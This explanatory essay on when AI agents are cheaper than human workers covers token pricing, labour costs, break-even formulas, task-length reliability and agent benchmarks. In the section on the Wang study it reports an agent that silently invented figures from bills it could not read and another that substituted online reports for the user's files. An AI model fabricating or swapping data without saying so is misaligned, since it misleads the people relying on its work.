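# When AI agents are cheaper than human workers, and when clients still pay for a person

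## What an AI agent and a human worker each cost

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues whatever text it receives. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a shift in AI development from tools that a worker uses to agents that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out. Its first examples are Operator, which types and clicks in a web browser, and Codex, which does software work in several steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Operator in January 2025 and Codex in May.

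AI agents now do work that firms otherwise pay office staff to do. The costs are awkward to compare because a firm pays for an agent by the amount of text the model processes, and for an employee by the hour or the month.

### How an agent's bill adds up

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges different rates for input (text sent to the model), cached input (repeated text the model has recently processed) and output (text the model produces). Output costs the most because the model generates it one token at a time.

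McKinsey's guide *Where AI agents pay off* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while a small older model cost $0.20 and $1.25. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists the same rates for GPT-5.5. Late-2026 rates for newer models are in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and on the *Pricing* page of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

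| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Anthropic |

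Prices differ more between models than they have changed over time. Haiku costs one-eightieth as much as Fable. Prices for top models have moved in both directions. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor, which cost $10 and $50 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, but more expensive than GPT-5.5 was in the summer.

An agent run that reads 3 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $15 + $3 = $18 at GPT-5.5 prices. Three million tokens is more than two million words. Few office tasks involve that much text, but most of what the agent reads is the same text repeated.

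*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains why Codex sends the model the whole history with every request. The agent program first sends the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The program opens the file, adds the contents to the earlier text and sends all of it back, because Codex treats each request as self-contained. This repeats until the model returns a final message, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls.

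Some arithmetic shows how fast this grows. Suppose the first request holds 12,000 tokens and every step adds 9,000, of which the model writes 4,000 and a tool returns 5,000. Over *n* steps the model reads

12,000 × *n* + 9,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

In the $18 run, the agent reads 300,000 + 2,700,000 = 3 million tokens over 25 steps and writes 100,000. Only 228,000 of the tokens it reads are new; the rest it had already read in earlier steps. A run of 50 steps doubles the tokens written but almost quadruples the tokens read, to 11.6 million.

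Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the processed text for a while, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it charges the lower cached rate for that part. With GPT-5.5, the run then costs $1.14 for new input, $1.39 for repeated input and $3 for output, a total of $5.53 instead of $18. With Claude Fable 5.2, caching cuts the bill from $28 ($24 for input and $4 for output) to about $6.83, even though Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes.

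The saving is easily lost because the text must match exactly from the beginning. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, so the stored text no longer matched. Codex also replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation grows too long.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The agents used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The researchers broke down the costs of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its largest expense was reading cached tokens, although an output token cost fifty times as much as a cached one. With Fable 5.2, an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one, so re-reading is probably a smaller share of the bill today.

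Their results also show that it is hard to quote a price for a task in advance. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but the gap could be as large as thirty times. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a spread of only 1.34 times between reruns of identical coding tasks, so the thirty-fold gap looks like a rare worst case. The time a person would need doesn't predict the cost well either. Of the problems that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

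Spending more did not reliably improve results either. Accuracy levelled off at moderate cost, and in the most expensive runs the models often viewed and edited the same file repeatedly. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. Newer models now outperform all eight, and the token counts will have changed too, but a customer still pays for the tokens used in a failed run.

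Both companies also charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and OpenAI rents out a computing environment for $0.03 to $1.92 per twenty minutes, depending on its memory. Work that can wait costs half as much at Anthropic, and faster output from Fable 5.2 costs double. Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5, costs 58 cents, or 43 cents with caching. It uses 50,000 input tokens, a sixtieth as many as the $18 run, and the gap between the two bills is a good reason to be cautious about any single figure for what an agent costs.

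### Costs outside the token bill

Before an agent can do useful work in a company, someone has to write down how the work is done, connect the agent to the customer records or the accounting system, decide what it may change there, and test it. Afterwards the firm pays for failed attempts and maintenance. It also pays a checking cost, which covers the time people spend briefing the agent and judging whether its work is acceptable.

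According to McKinsey, tokens frequently make up 20 to 25% of the variable cost of a bank's customer service agent, and human oversight makes up 70 to 75%. Tokens account for a larger share in code generation. When a bank takes on new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. The fixed costs are cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who keep the agent working. Agents in daily use often need adjusting every couple of days, as models, company systems and rules change.

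An AI agent costs less per customer as volume rises, because some of its costs are fixed. In one of McKinsey's cases, a conversational agent that handles 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer. At 5,000 customers, the total rises to only $15,000 to $20,000, or $3 to $4 per customer. A small firm with forty new clients a year doesn't get this saving. McKinsey advises companies on these projects and the figures are its own analysis, so they are better evidence of which costs exist than of their exact size.

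The cost per accepted result is everything a firm spends to obtain one piece of work that meets the required standard, including failed attempts, checking and redoing. This is the figure to compare with a wage. The cost ratio, which divides the agent's computing cost for a task by the human cost of the same task, is far easier to find but leaves out most of these items.

### What an hour of human work costs

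The wage is also only part of a bill. Full labour cost means wages plus payroll taxes, benefits, recruitment, equipment and management.

The official US figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). In June 2026 private employers paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked, $32.82 of it in wages and $14.07 in benefits. For full-time workers the total was $54.00. The Bureau of Labor Statistics broke the benefits down for March 2026, when the total stood at $46.60:

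- insurance, nearly all of it health insurance: $3.62
- paid leave: $3.54
- legally required contributions, mainly Social Security and Medicare: $3.38
- overtime premiums, bonuses and the like: $1.90
- retirement plans: $1.57

Labour costs vary widely by occupation. In the same month, private employers spent an average of $78.10 an hour on management and professional work and $36.42 an hour on office and administrative support. These figures understate the full cost of labour because the survey covers only pay and benefits, not recruitment, a desk, software licences or a manager's time. The survey also excludes the self-employed, including freelancers whom a firm might hire for a single task.

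At these rates, the $18 run costs as much as about fourteen minutes of a professional's time, or half an hour of an office clerk's. If the run does a task that would take the professional eight hours, it costs 3% of the professional's roughly $625, or less than 1% with caching. Having the professional check the result for half an hour adds $39, more than twice the cost of the uncached run. A further fall in token prices would therefore save such a firm little, whereas cutting the check to ten minutes would save about $26.

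Management is the part of labour cost that could be either higher or lower for an agent than for a person. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work and are supervised partly to stop them shirking. Developers can in principle build agents that don't shirk. But agents may be harder to control and coordinate with, because nobody can see clearly what they are optimising for.

### Why a cheap task does not by itself remove a job

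A task is a piece of work with a definable result, such as reconciling a month's bank statements. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person a wage to do and take responsibility for.

Handing a task to an agent doesn't by itself lower a firm's wage bill. Suppose an accounts clerk spends eight hours of a forty-hour week on reconciliation, and an agent can do it for $18. At $36.42 an hour, the clerk's time on that task costs $291 a week. But the firm still pays the clerk for forty hours, so its costs rise by $18. To gain anything, it must cut the clerk's hours or find other work for those eight hours that is worth at least as much. A firm with five such clerks could instead spread the remaining work over four of them. That works if the tasks can move between clerks, but often they can't, because the clerk who knows the client also answers the client's calls.

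Part of the time an agent frees also goes into overseeing it. In McKinsey's illustration, opening one bank account takes five to seven agents, several conventional software systems and two to four teams of people to oversee the work. The cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Some of the people stay, but they now handle exceptions and review work.

Economists call it substitution when AI does work instead of a person, and augmentation when a person does more or better work with AI. The same software at the same price can do both, depending on whether one looks at a task, a worker's job, or the number of jobs at a firm. When an agent reconciles statements for a clerk, it substitutes for the clerk in that task. If the clerk then handles more clients, the agent has augmented the clerk in the job. If the firm lets one of its clerks go as a result, the agent has led to substitution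 at the level of jobs.

Lower costs can also create work that nobody did before. McKinsey gives the example of personal service for bank customers who are well off but not rich, which banks have found hard to justify at scale. An agent that serves these customers may not replace anyone, and the people who oversee it may be new hires.

Price lists and wage statistics cannot show which of these outcomes is the usual one, but several other kinds of evidence help answer that question, each covering a different part. Economic models identify the combination of failure rate, checking cost and price at which replacing a worker with an agent saves money. Tests that give agents and professionals the same work measure how often an agent's result is good enough and what each side costs. Tests on tasks of different lengths show whether the agent's advantage holds as the work gets longer. Payment records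 show how much firms spend on AI, including large bills, and whether they spend less on people at the same time.

Revenue has to be considered separately from cost, because a firm does not benefit from a cheaper service that its clients will not buy. Research on professional services and experiments with clients examine whether buyers accept a machine's work and how much less they will pay for it. Workplace measurements can show whether staff who have AI get more done, and employment records can show whether firms that adopt it go on to hire fewer people. Executives give their reasons for cutting jobs, slowing recruitment or hiring people back in their companies' own statements.

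## When replacement pays: models of failure, checking and price

### The break-even rule

Whether it pays to hand a job to an AI agent depends heavily on what happens when the agent's work is bad. Either the checker notices and a person does the job again, or nobody notices and the firm bears the consequences. A short formula combines these outcomes with the costs of computing and checking. It uses six quantities:

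- *H*: what the job costs when a person does it
- *a*: what the agent's computing costs
- *v*: the checking cost
- *p*: the chance that the agent's work is acceptable
- *d*: the share of bad work that the checker catches and a person then redoes
- *L*: the loss when bad work reaches the client

Every job costs *a* + *v*. A share 1 − *p* of jobs also go wrong, and each of those costs *H* if the checker catches it and *L* if not. The average cost of a job is therefore

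*C* = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Replacing the person pays when *C* plus the AI discount is below *H*. The AI discount is how much less a client will pay for a service because AI provides it.

Take a job that costs $240 when a person does it. The agent's attempt costs $8, the check costs $45, the agent's work is acceptable 70% of the time, and a bad result that reaches the client costs the firm $2,000. If the checker catches 90% of the bad work, the average cost is

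$8 + $45 + 0.3 × (0.9 × $240 + 0.1 × $2,000) = $177.80,

and the firm saves $62.20 per job. If the checker catches only 60%, the cost rises to $336.20 and the firm loses almost $100 on every job it hands over. The agent, its price and its error rate are the same in both cases. The break-even catch rate is about 78%, and making the agent free would only lower it to about 77%.

The firm also loses its full $62.20 saving if it charges $400 for the job and the client negotiates a discount of about 16%.

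Some work isn't worth checking. Without a check, the job costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*, so checking saves money only if *v* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *H*). In the example, with the better checker, a bad result must cost the firm more than about $407 for checking to be worthwhile.

The formula leaves out human errors, which biases the comparison against the agent. Suppose people get the job wrong 5% of the time and nobody checks their work. The expected loss of $100 raises the cost of human work to $340, whether a person does the job from the start or redoes the agent's work. With the better checker, the agent's cost rises to $204.80 and the saving grows from $62 to $135. With the weaker checker, the agent costs $354.20, only slightly more than a person. If people err more than about 6% of the time, the agent is cheaper even with the weaker checker. A firm that measures its agents' errors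 but not its employees' will therefore replace too few people.

### Longer tasks and repeated attempts

A single figure for *p* hides the length of the job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model roughly fits METR's early results. In this model the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. If the time horizon is *T*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

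2^(−*t*/*T*).

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task has many steps, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task.

If the firm keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it needs 2^(*t*/*T*) attempts on average, so the agent's cost grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the human's grows in proportion to it. The table uses a time horizon of eight hours and a person who costs $80 an hour. For each hour the task would take a person, an attempt costs $2 for computing and $16 for twelve minutes of the person's time to check it.

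| Task length | Chance of success | Average attempts | Agent, computing only | Agent with checking | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 71% | 1.4 | $11 | $102 | $320 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2 | $32 | $288 | $640 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 4 | $128 | $1,152 | $1,280 |
| 24 hours | 13% | 8 | $384 | $3,456 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | 3% | 32 | $2,560 | $23,040 | $3,200 |

On computing costs alone, the agent is cheaper than a human worker for tasks of up to about 43 hours. Including the cost of checking lowers the limit to about 17 hours. Halving the price of computing would add only 40 minutes to that limit, but doubling the time horizon would double it. Tests on tasks of different lengths are needed to show whether measured cost ratios follow such a curve.

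The alarming figures in the bottom rows assume that the firm keeps retrying the agent, but no sensible manager would pay for 32 attempts. If the firm lets the agent try the 40-hour task once and then gives it to a person if the agent fails, it pays $720 for the attempt and an average of about $3,100 for the person. The total is $3,820, or 19% more than using the person from the start. This policy reduces the loss from trying the agent on a task that is too long for it, but the break-even length is still 17 hours, because one attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the human's cost.

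Retrying also works less well than the table implies, because the table treats attempts as independent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases, so an agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

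A constant failure rate never fit the data perfectly. Under a constant rate, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis of the data found that every model's failure rate declines during a task. The revised formula is 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*), where *k* = 1 gives the constant rate and a lower *k* means that the failure rate falls during the task. Agents had a *k* of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37.

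With *k* at 0.6, the break-even length in the example rises from 17 hours to about 29, but predicted reliability on short tasks falls. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to seven minutes under the constant rate, but only up to about 25 seconds under the revised formula. Another formula that fits METR's data slightly better gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the revised formula does, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. That uncertainty matters to any firm whose *L* is large, since it needs reliability in this range.

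A falling curve may also be weak evidence of what happens within a task. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the average failure rate can appear to decline even when each task's rate is constant. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that METR's kind of curve can't rule it out. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied length within families of similar tasks, over 10,664 runs, and a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at some length. So a constant rate fits reasonably well for tasks of one kind, and a mixture of kinds could explain much of the decline that Ord now accepts.

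Variation between tasks matters more to a firm in practice. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. A manager who estimates *p* from a published horizon could be badly wrong about a particular job, and would do better to try the agent on thirty past examples of it.

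### Splitting the work and saving what is usable

The obvious way to limit exponential growth is to cut a long task into pieces and check each one, so that a failure means redoing only that piece. Suppose each check in the earlier example also costs a fixed $20, because the checker has to get to know the work again. Under the constant failure rate, a 24-hour task costs $3,616 if the agent attempts it whole. Eight three-hour pieces cost about $768, well below the human's $1,920. Cutting further doesn't help, because the fixed cost of the checks adds up. With half-hour pieces, the task needs 48 checks and the total is about $1,450. If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting gives up some of that benefit because each piece starts again at the higher initial rate, but it still halves the cost in this example.

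An experiment by Zhao suggests a second benefit of short assignments. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of sums in which each answer depended on the one before. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model showed a larger drop. Neither model is close to the best agents now on sale, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction supports giving agents short assignments with only the material they need.

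Work can be split only if its parts can be checked separately, as a month's invoices can. A legal strategy or a software design does not divide easily, because a mistake made in the second hour may not become visible until the twentieth, after each piece has passed its own check.

Firms can also keep part of a failed attempt, whereas the break-even rule assumes that a person starts again from nothing. If half of the agent's work is usable, redoing the rest costs $120 instead of $240, and the average cost with the better checker falls from $177.80 to $145.40. With the weaker checker it falls from $336.20 to $314.60, still far above $240, because most of the damage comes from undetected errors. Keeping the usable part can cost more than it saves when a person has to work out the agent's reasoning before correcting it.

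### If agents get cheaper faster than checking does

So far the checking cost has been a fixed number. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask what happens when work gets cheaper to do but not to check. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for an error to show, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to come to light. Firms automate a task when the first cost is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it when the second is below a budget that depends on how much a failure would cost them. This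 gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but nothing comparable moves them from right to left, so the runaway risk zone grows. Catalini and colleagues add two reasons why verification may even become more expensive. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which agents take over. Experts who correct agents also leave records that developers can use to train better agents, which speeds up automation further.

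The break-even rule shows why a firm might knowingly use agents in the risky zone. Suppose the firm in the example bears only $400 of the $2,000 loss, and its clients or the public bear the rest. Checking then costs the firm more than it saves. The firm runs the agent unchecked at an average cost of $128 per job and saves $112, while others lose an average of $480. Stricter liability would change this calculation by making the firm bear more of *L*. This is one reason the professions, which have their own liability rules, need separate treatment.

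Much of the argument depends on the assumption that humans will keep doing the checking, which is partly true by definition. In the model, a check that becomes measurable, such as an automatic software test, counts as execution, which machines can do. Only the checks that machines can't do still count as verification. It matters how fast checks move from one category to the other, but the paper offers no estimate. Many have already moved in programming and mathematics, where test suites run without a person and software can check a formal proof line by line. There is no equivalent for a memo on whether to enter a new market.

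Agents can also check other agents, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, since two models with similar training may share blind spots. In the running example, a firm could add an $8 AI checker to the weaker human checker, who catches 60% of bad work. If the AI also catches 60% of what the human misses, together they catch 84%, the average cost falls to about $217, and replacing the human worker saves money. If the AI catches only 20% of what the human misses, they catch 68%, the average cost is about $302, and replacement doesn't save money. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap in blind spots is large but don't measure it. A firm can measure it cheaply by planting known errors and counting how many both checkers miss.

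Another weakness of the model is that it counts slow feedback against agents but not against people. An employee's bad investment takes as many years to discover as an agent's. Employers have long dealt with this by relying on qualifications, track records and the threat of dismissal instead of inspecting everything. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to distrust agents only to the extent that those substitutes don't work for them, or that agents produce far more output than anyone can sample. The second worry seems better founded, and measured delays in reviewing AI-written work are directly relevant to it. Catalini and colleagues have identified a real bottleneck, but their conclusion that it must get worse comes from their assumptions.

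### Who decides, and who bears the risk

The break-even rule treats the firm as the only decision-maker, but in practice an employee often decides whether to use an agent and how carefully to check its output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice. Its cost formula is close to the one above, except that the person is fallible and chooses how much effort to put into checking. The employee weighs success against their own effort, while the employer cares more about success and less about that effort.

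Employees in the model switch abruptly between doing the work by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking, because the gain from delegating is either positive or negative overall. A small difference in how well two people spot errors can lead them to work in different ways.

A better agent can therefore make results worse. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the employee and 26 to the employer. Suppose an employee is poor at spotting errors and needs 1 point of effort to do the task by hand. Delegating without a check would lose this person 1.4 points through the lower success rate, so the employee does the work by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 points, less than the effort saved, and the employee delegates. The employer's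 success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. It loses 1.3 points and recovers 0.3 from the lower effort, so it is 1 point worse off with the better AI.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate a catch rate from real work, using records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. One clinician working alone got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%). The AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%), and the two together in 15 (39.5%). With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. By the model's estimate, this clinician caught and could correct only about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and chance could easily explain the differences in accuracy. Even so, it is a useful warning against assuming that an expert who looks at an AI's output will catch 90% of its errors.

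Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, keep the firm as decision-maker and put a price on the risks of using a person or an agent. A person's cost includes the risk of errors, absence and resignation, while an agent's includes the risk of unreliable work, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm gives a task to the agent when the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower. This rule is nearly self-evident, but it includes costs that the break-even rule leaves out, such as the cost of an employee quitting halfway through a project.

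In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the cheapest arrangement for any single task is normally all human or all agent. Firms still end up with a mix of people and agents because risk differs between tasks, even without a law reserving work for people or any special benefit from teamwork. Where the same agent could do the work of two employees, the more expensive one is easier to replace, though Banerjee and colleagues caution that this doesn't show skilled workers are more exposed in general. Their results rest on assumed costs and include no estimates for actual firms.

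### Fixed costs and scale

Banerjee and colleagues divide the one-time cost of an AI system by the number of times the firm uses it. The break-even rule needs the same correction. If setting up the agent costs $20,000 and each job saves $62.20, the firm needs 322 jobs to recover the setup cost. A firm with 1,000 such jobs a year would take about four months, while a firm with 50 would take more than six years, by which time the system will be long out of date.

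The best-known study of this effect is *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It examines which tasks firms would save money by automating with computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Earlier research had examined which tasks AI could do. In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating that task would save about $14,000 a year, much less than a vision system cost to build and maintain. Across the US economy, the study found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work that firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time.

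Those results describe an older technology. A vision system of that kind needed new training data and engineering for each task, whereas one language model can handle both invoices and contracts, and the customer pays by the token. This removes much of the fixed cost that protected the bakers. Each firm still has to do its own set-up work, so workers at small firms with unusual procedures keep some of the same protection. An agent sold ready-made for a standard task, such as bookkeeping in a popular accounting program, spreads the set-up cost over thousands of customers.

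### Linked tasks

Most jobs are part of a larger process, and one weak step can spoil the whole result. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) introduced a way to model this. Economists call such models O-ring models, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the simplest version, multiplying the chances that each step goes right gives the chance that the product works.

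If a product works only when ten steps all succeed, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. If an agent with a 70% success rate takes over one step and nobody checks its work, that figure falls to 64%. If a working product is worth $2,000, the substitution reduces the average value of each product by about $530, however little the agent costs. The loss is larger for firms whose other steps are more reliable.

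The same multiplication can make the remaining workers more valuable. If agents do nine of ten steps cheaply and reliably, the output depends on the tenth, and a firm will pay well for someone who does it properly. Catalini and colleagues cite work by Jones and Tonetti (2026), who apply the idea to the whole economy and find that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. But this protects the remaining workers only until agents can do the tenth step too, because the firm can then automate the whole process.

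The order of the steps matters too. Banerjee and colleagues describe a model by Demirer and others (2026) in which agents take over runs of neighbouring steps. If an agent does steps three, four and five, a person may need to check only the result of step five. At $45 a check, that saves $90. A firm might therefore give an agent a step that the agent does no better than a person, to avoid two handovers. But errors accumulate along the run, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time leave a 27% chance that the result is wrong. Handing over a run is therefore risky unless errors are easy to see at the end.

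### When lower prices bring more work

Everything so far holds the number of jobs constant. If agents make a service cheaper, clients may buy more of it, and each additional job still needs some human time.

In the running example with the better checker, a job that used to take $240 of human labour now takes $109.80, made up of $45 for checking and an average of $64.80 for redoing bad work. To keep the same people busy, the firm needs about 2.2 times as many jobs. If it passes the whole saving on to its clients, the price falls by 16%, from $400 to $337.80. For that cut to more than double demand, the price elasticity would have to be about 4.6, which is very high. A more reliable agent allows a bigger price cut but leaves less human work in each job. If the agent's work were acceptable 95% of the time, the price could fall by about 42%, but the number of jobs would have to more than quadruple.

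Extra purchases of existing services may therefore not protect jobs. Entirely new work, like the personal banking service in McKinsey's example, is more promising. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will make many tasks worthwhile that people would never have attempted, such as collecting dozens of quotes for a repair or writing a small program for a single use, partly because an agent can keep trying after repeated failures at little cost. They support this with reasoning, not data on how much new work appears.

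In the example, a client who values the job at $200 would not have bought it when the human labour alone cost $240. At a total cost of $177.80, the firm can sell it at a small profit, and the sale creates $109.80 of new human work. If anyone can tell at a glance whether the agent has succeeded, as with a small program that either runs or doesn't, the job may become worthwhile at a far lower price, but it creates almost no work for a person.

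## Tests that give agents and professionals the same work

Researchers can measure several quantities in the break-even rule by giving agents and professionals the same assignments. They have done this with $25 tasks and with projects worth over $10,000. Agents that do well on one set of work often fail at another.

### People and agents recorded on sixteen tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents doing the same 16 computer tasks. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, hired 48 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, three for each task. The tasks included checking attendance data, modelling stock prices and designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any software, including AI, and a program recorded their keystrokes, mouse actions and screens.

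Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers grouped the recorded actions into steps, such as formatting a spreadsheet, to compare how people and agents worked. Automatic checks tested the results at several points in each task.

On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The paper's introduction gives a range of 88.3–96.6%, but the upper figure is the reduction in the number of actions, and an agent can type a whole file in one action. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less).

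Those are costs per attempt, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If the more expensive agent fails 40% of the time and a freelancer redoes the failed tasks, the rework adds $9.92 per task and cuts the saving from $22.40 to $12.48. At the professional rate of $78.10 an hour, that pays for less than ten minutes of checking.

Ten minutes may not be enough to check the work, given how the agents failed. One agent couldn't read images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied and searched for reports online instead. A checker can't tell invented numbers from real ones without going back to the bills, which means redoing much of the job.

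Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, but those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to time spent checking and debugging, and to these freelancers probably having less expertise. The evidence is weak because only about a dozen of the recordings involved AI, and about three of those showed people handing over the whole task.

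The researchers also tried splitting the work between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct result, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. This is a single demonstration, but it fits the study's general pattern, in which agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design work, and did best where a program could do the job reliably.

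Newer models have long overtaken the ones in this study. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent of 2024 completed 43% of 690 simple office tasks, while Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% at an average cost of 36 cents per task. Claude Fable 5 also did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. If each of these mistakes costs $100 to fix, they add an average of $1.90 per task, about five times the computing cost.

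### Whole freelance projects

Agents do much worse on complete projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 of them, mostly past jobs by freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated videos, music and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some cost over $10,000, and together they cost about $144,000. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, developed the index with the data company Scale AI.

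The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Three trained evaluators look at the brief and both versions, then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The agent's version is allowed small flaws if the professional's has similar ones. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The researchers rechecked every success and a random sample of 50 comparisons. The sample contained no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

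In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were obvious. Almost 18% of the agents' deliveries contained corrupted files, and other failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Computing costs averaged $2.34 per project.

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how far agents lower the cost of the whole bundle of projects, and call this "autoflation". For each project, they take the professional's price or the cost of the cheapest agent that succeeded, whichever is lower. If no agent succeeded, the professional's price stands. Writing *H* for the professional's price and *A* for the cheapest successful agent's cost,

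autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower of *H* and *A*) / (sum of *H*).

Suppose a bundle has a $200 project and an $800 project, and an agent succeeds only on the first, for $2. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $802, so autoflation is 19.8%.

The formula counts only successful attempts, as if the firm knew in advance which projects the agent would get right. Manus succeeded on projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. To find them, a firm would have needed to run the agent on all 240 projects, for about $560 at the average cost, and then check the results. Checking each project once, at 11.4 minutes per check, would have taken about 46 hours and cost about $3,560 at the professional rate. The firm would have spent over $4,100 to save $1,720, even though autoflation was positive.

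Automation rates have since risen quickly. The mid-2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| Model or agent | Automation rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | mid-2026 |
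| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | November 2026 |
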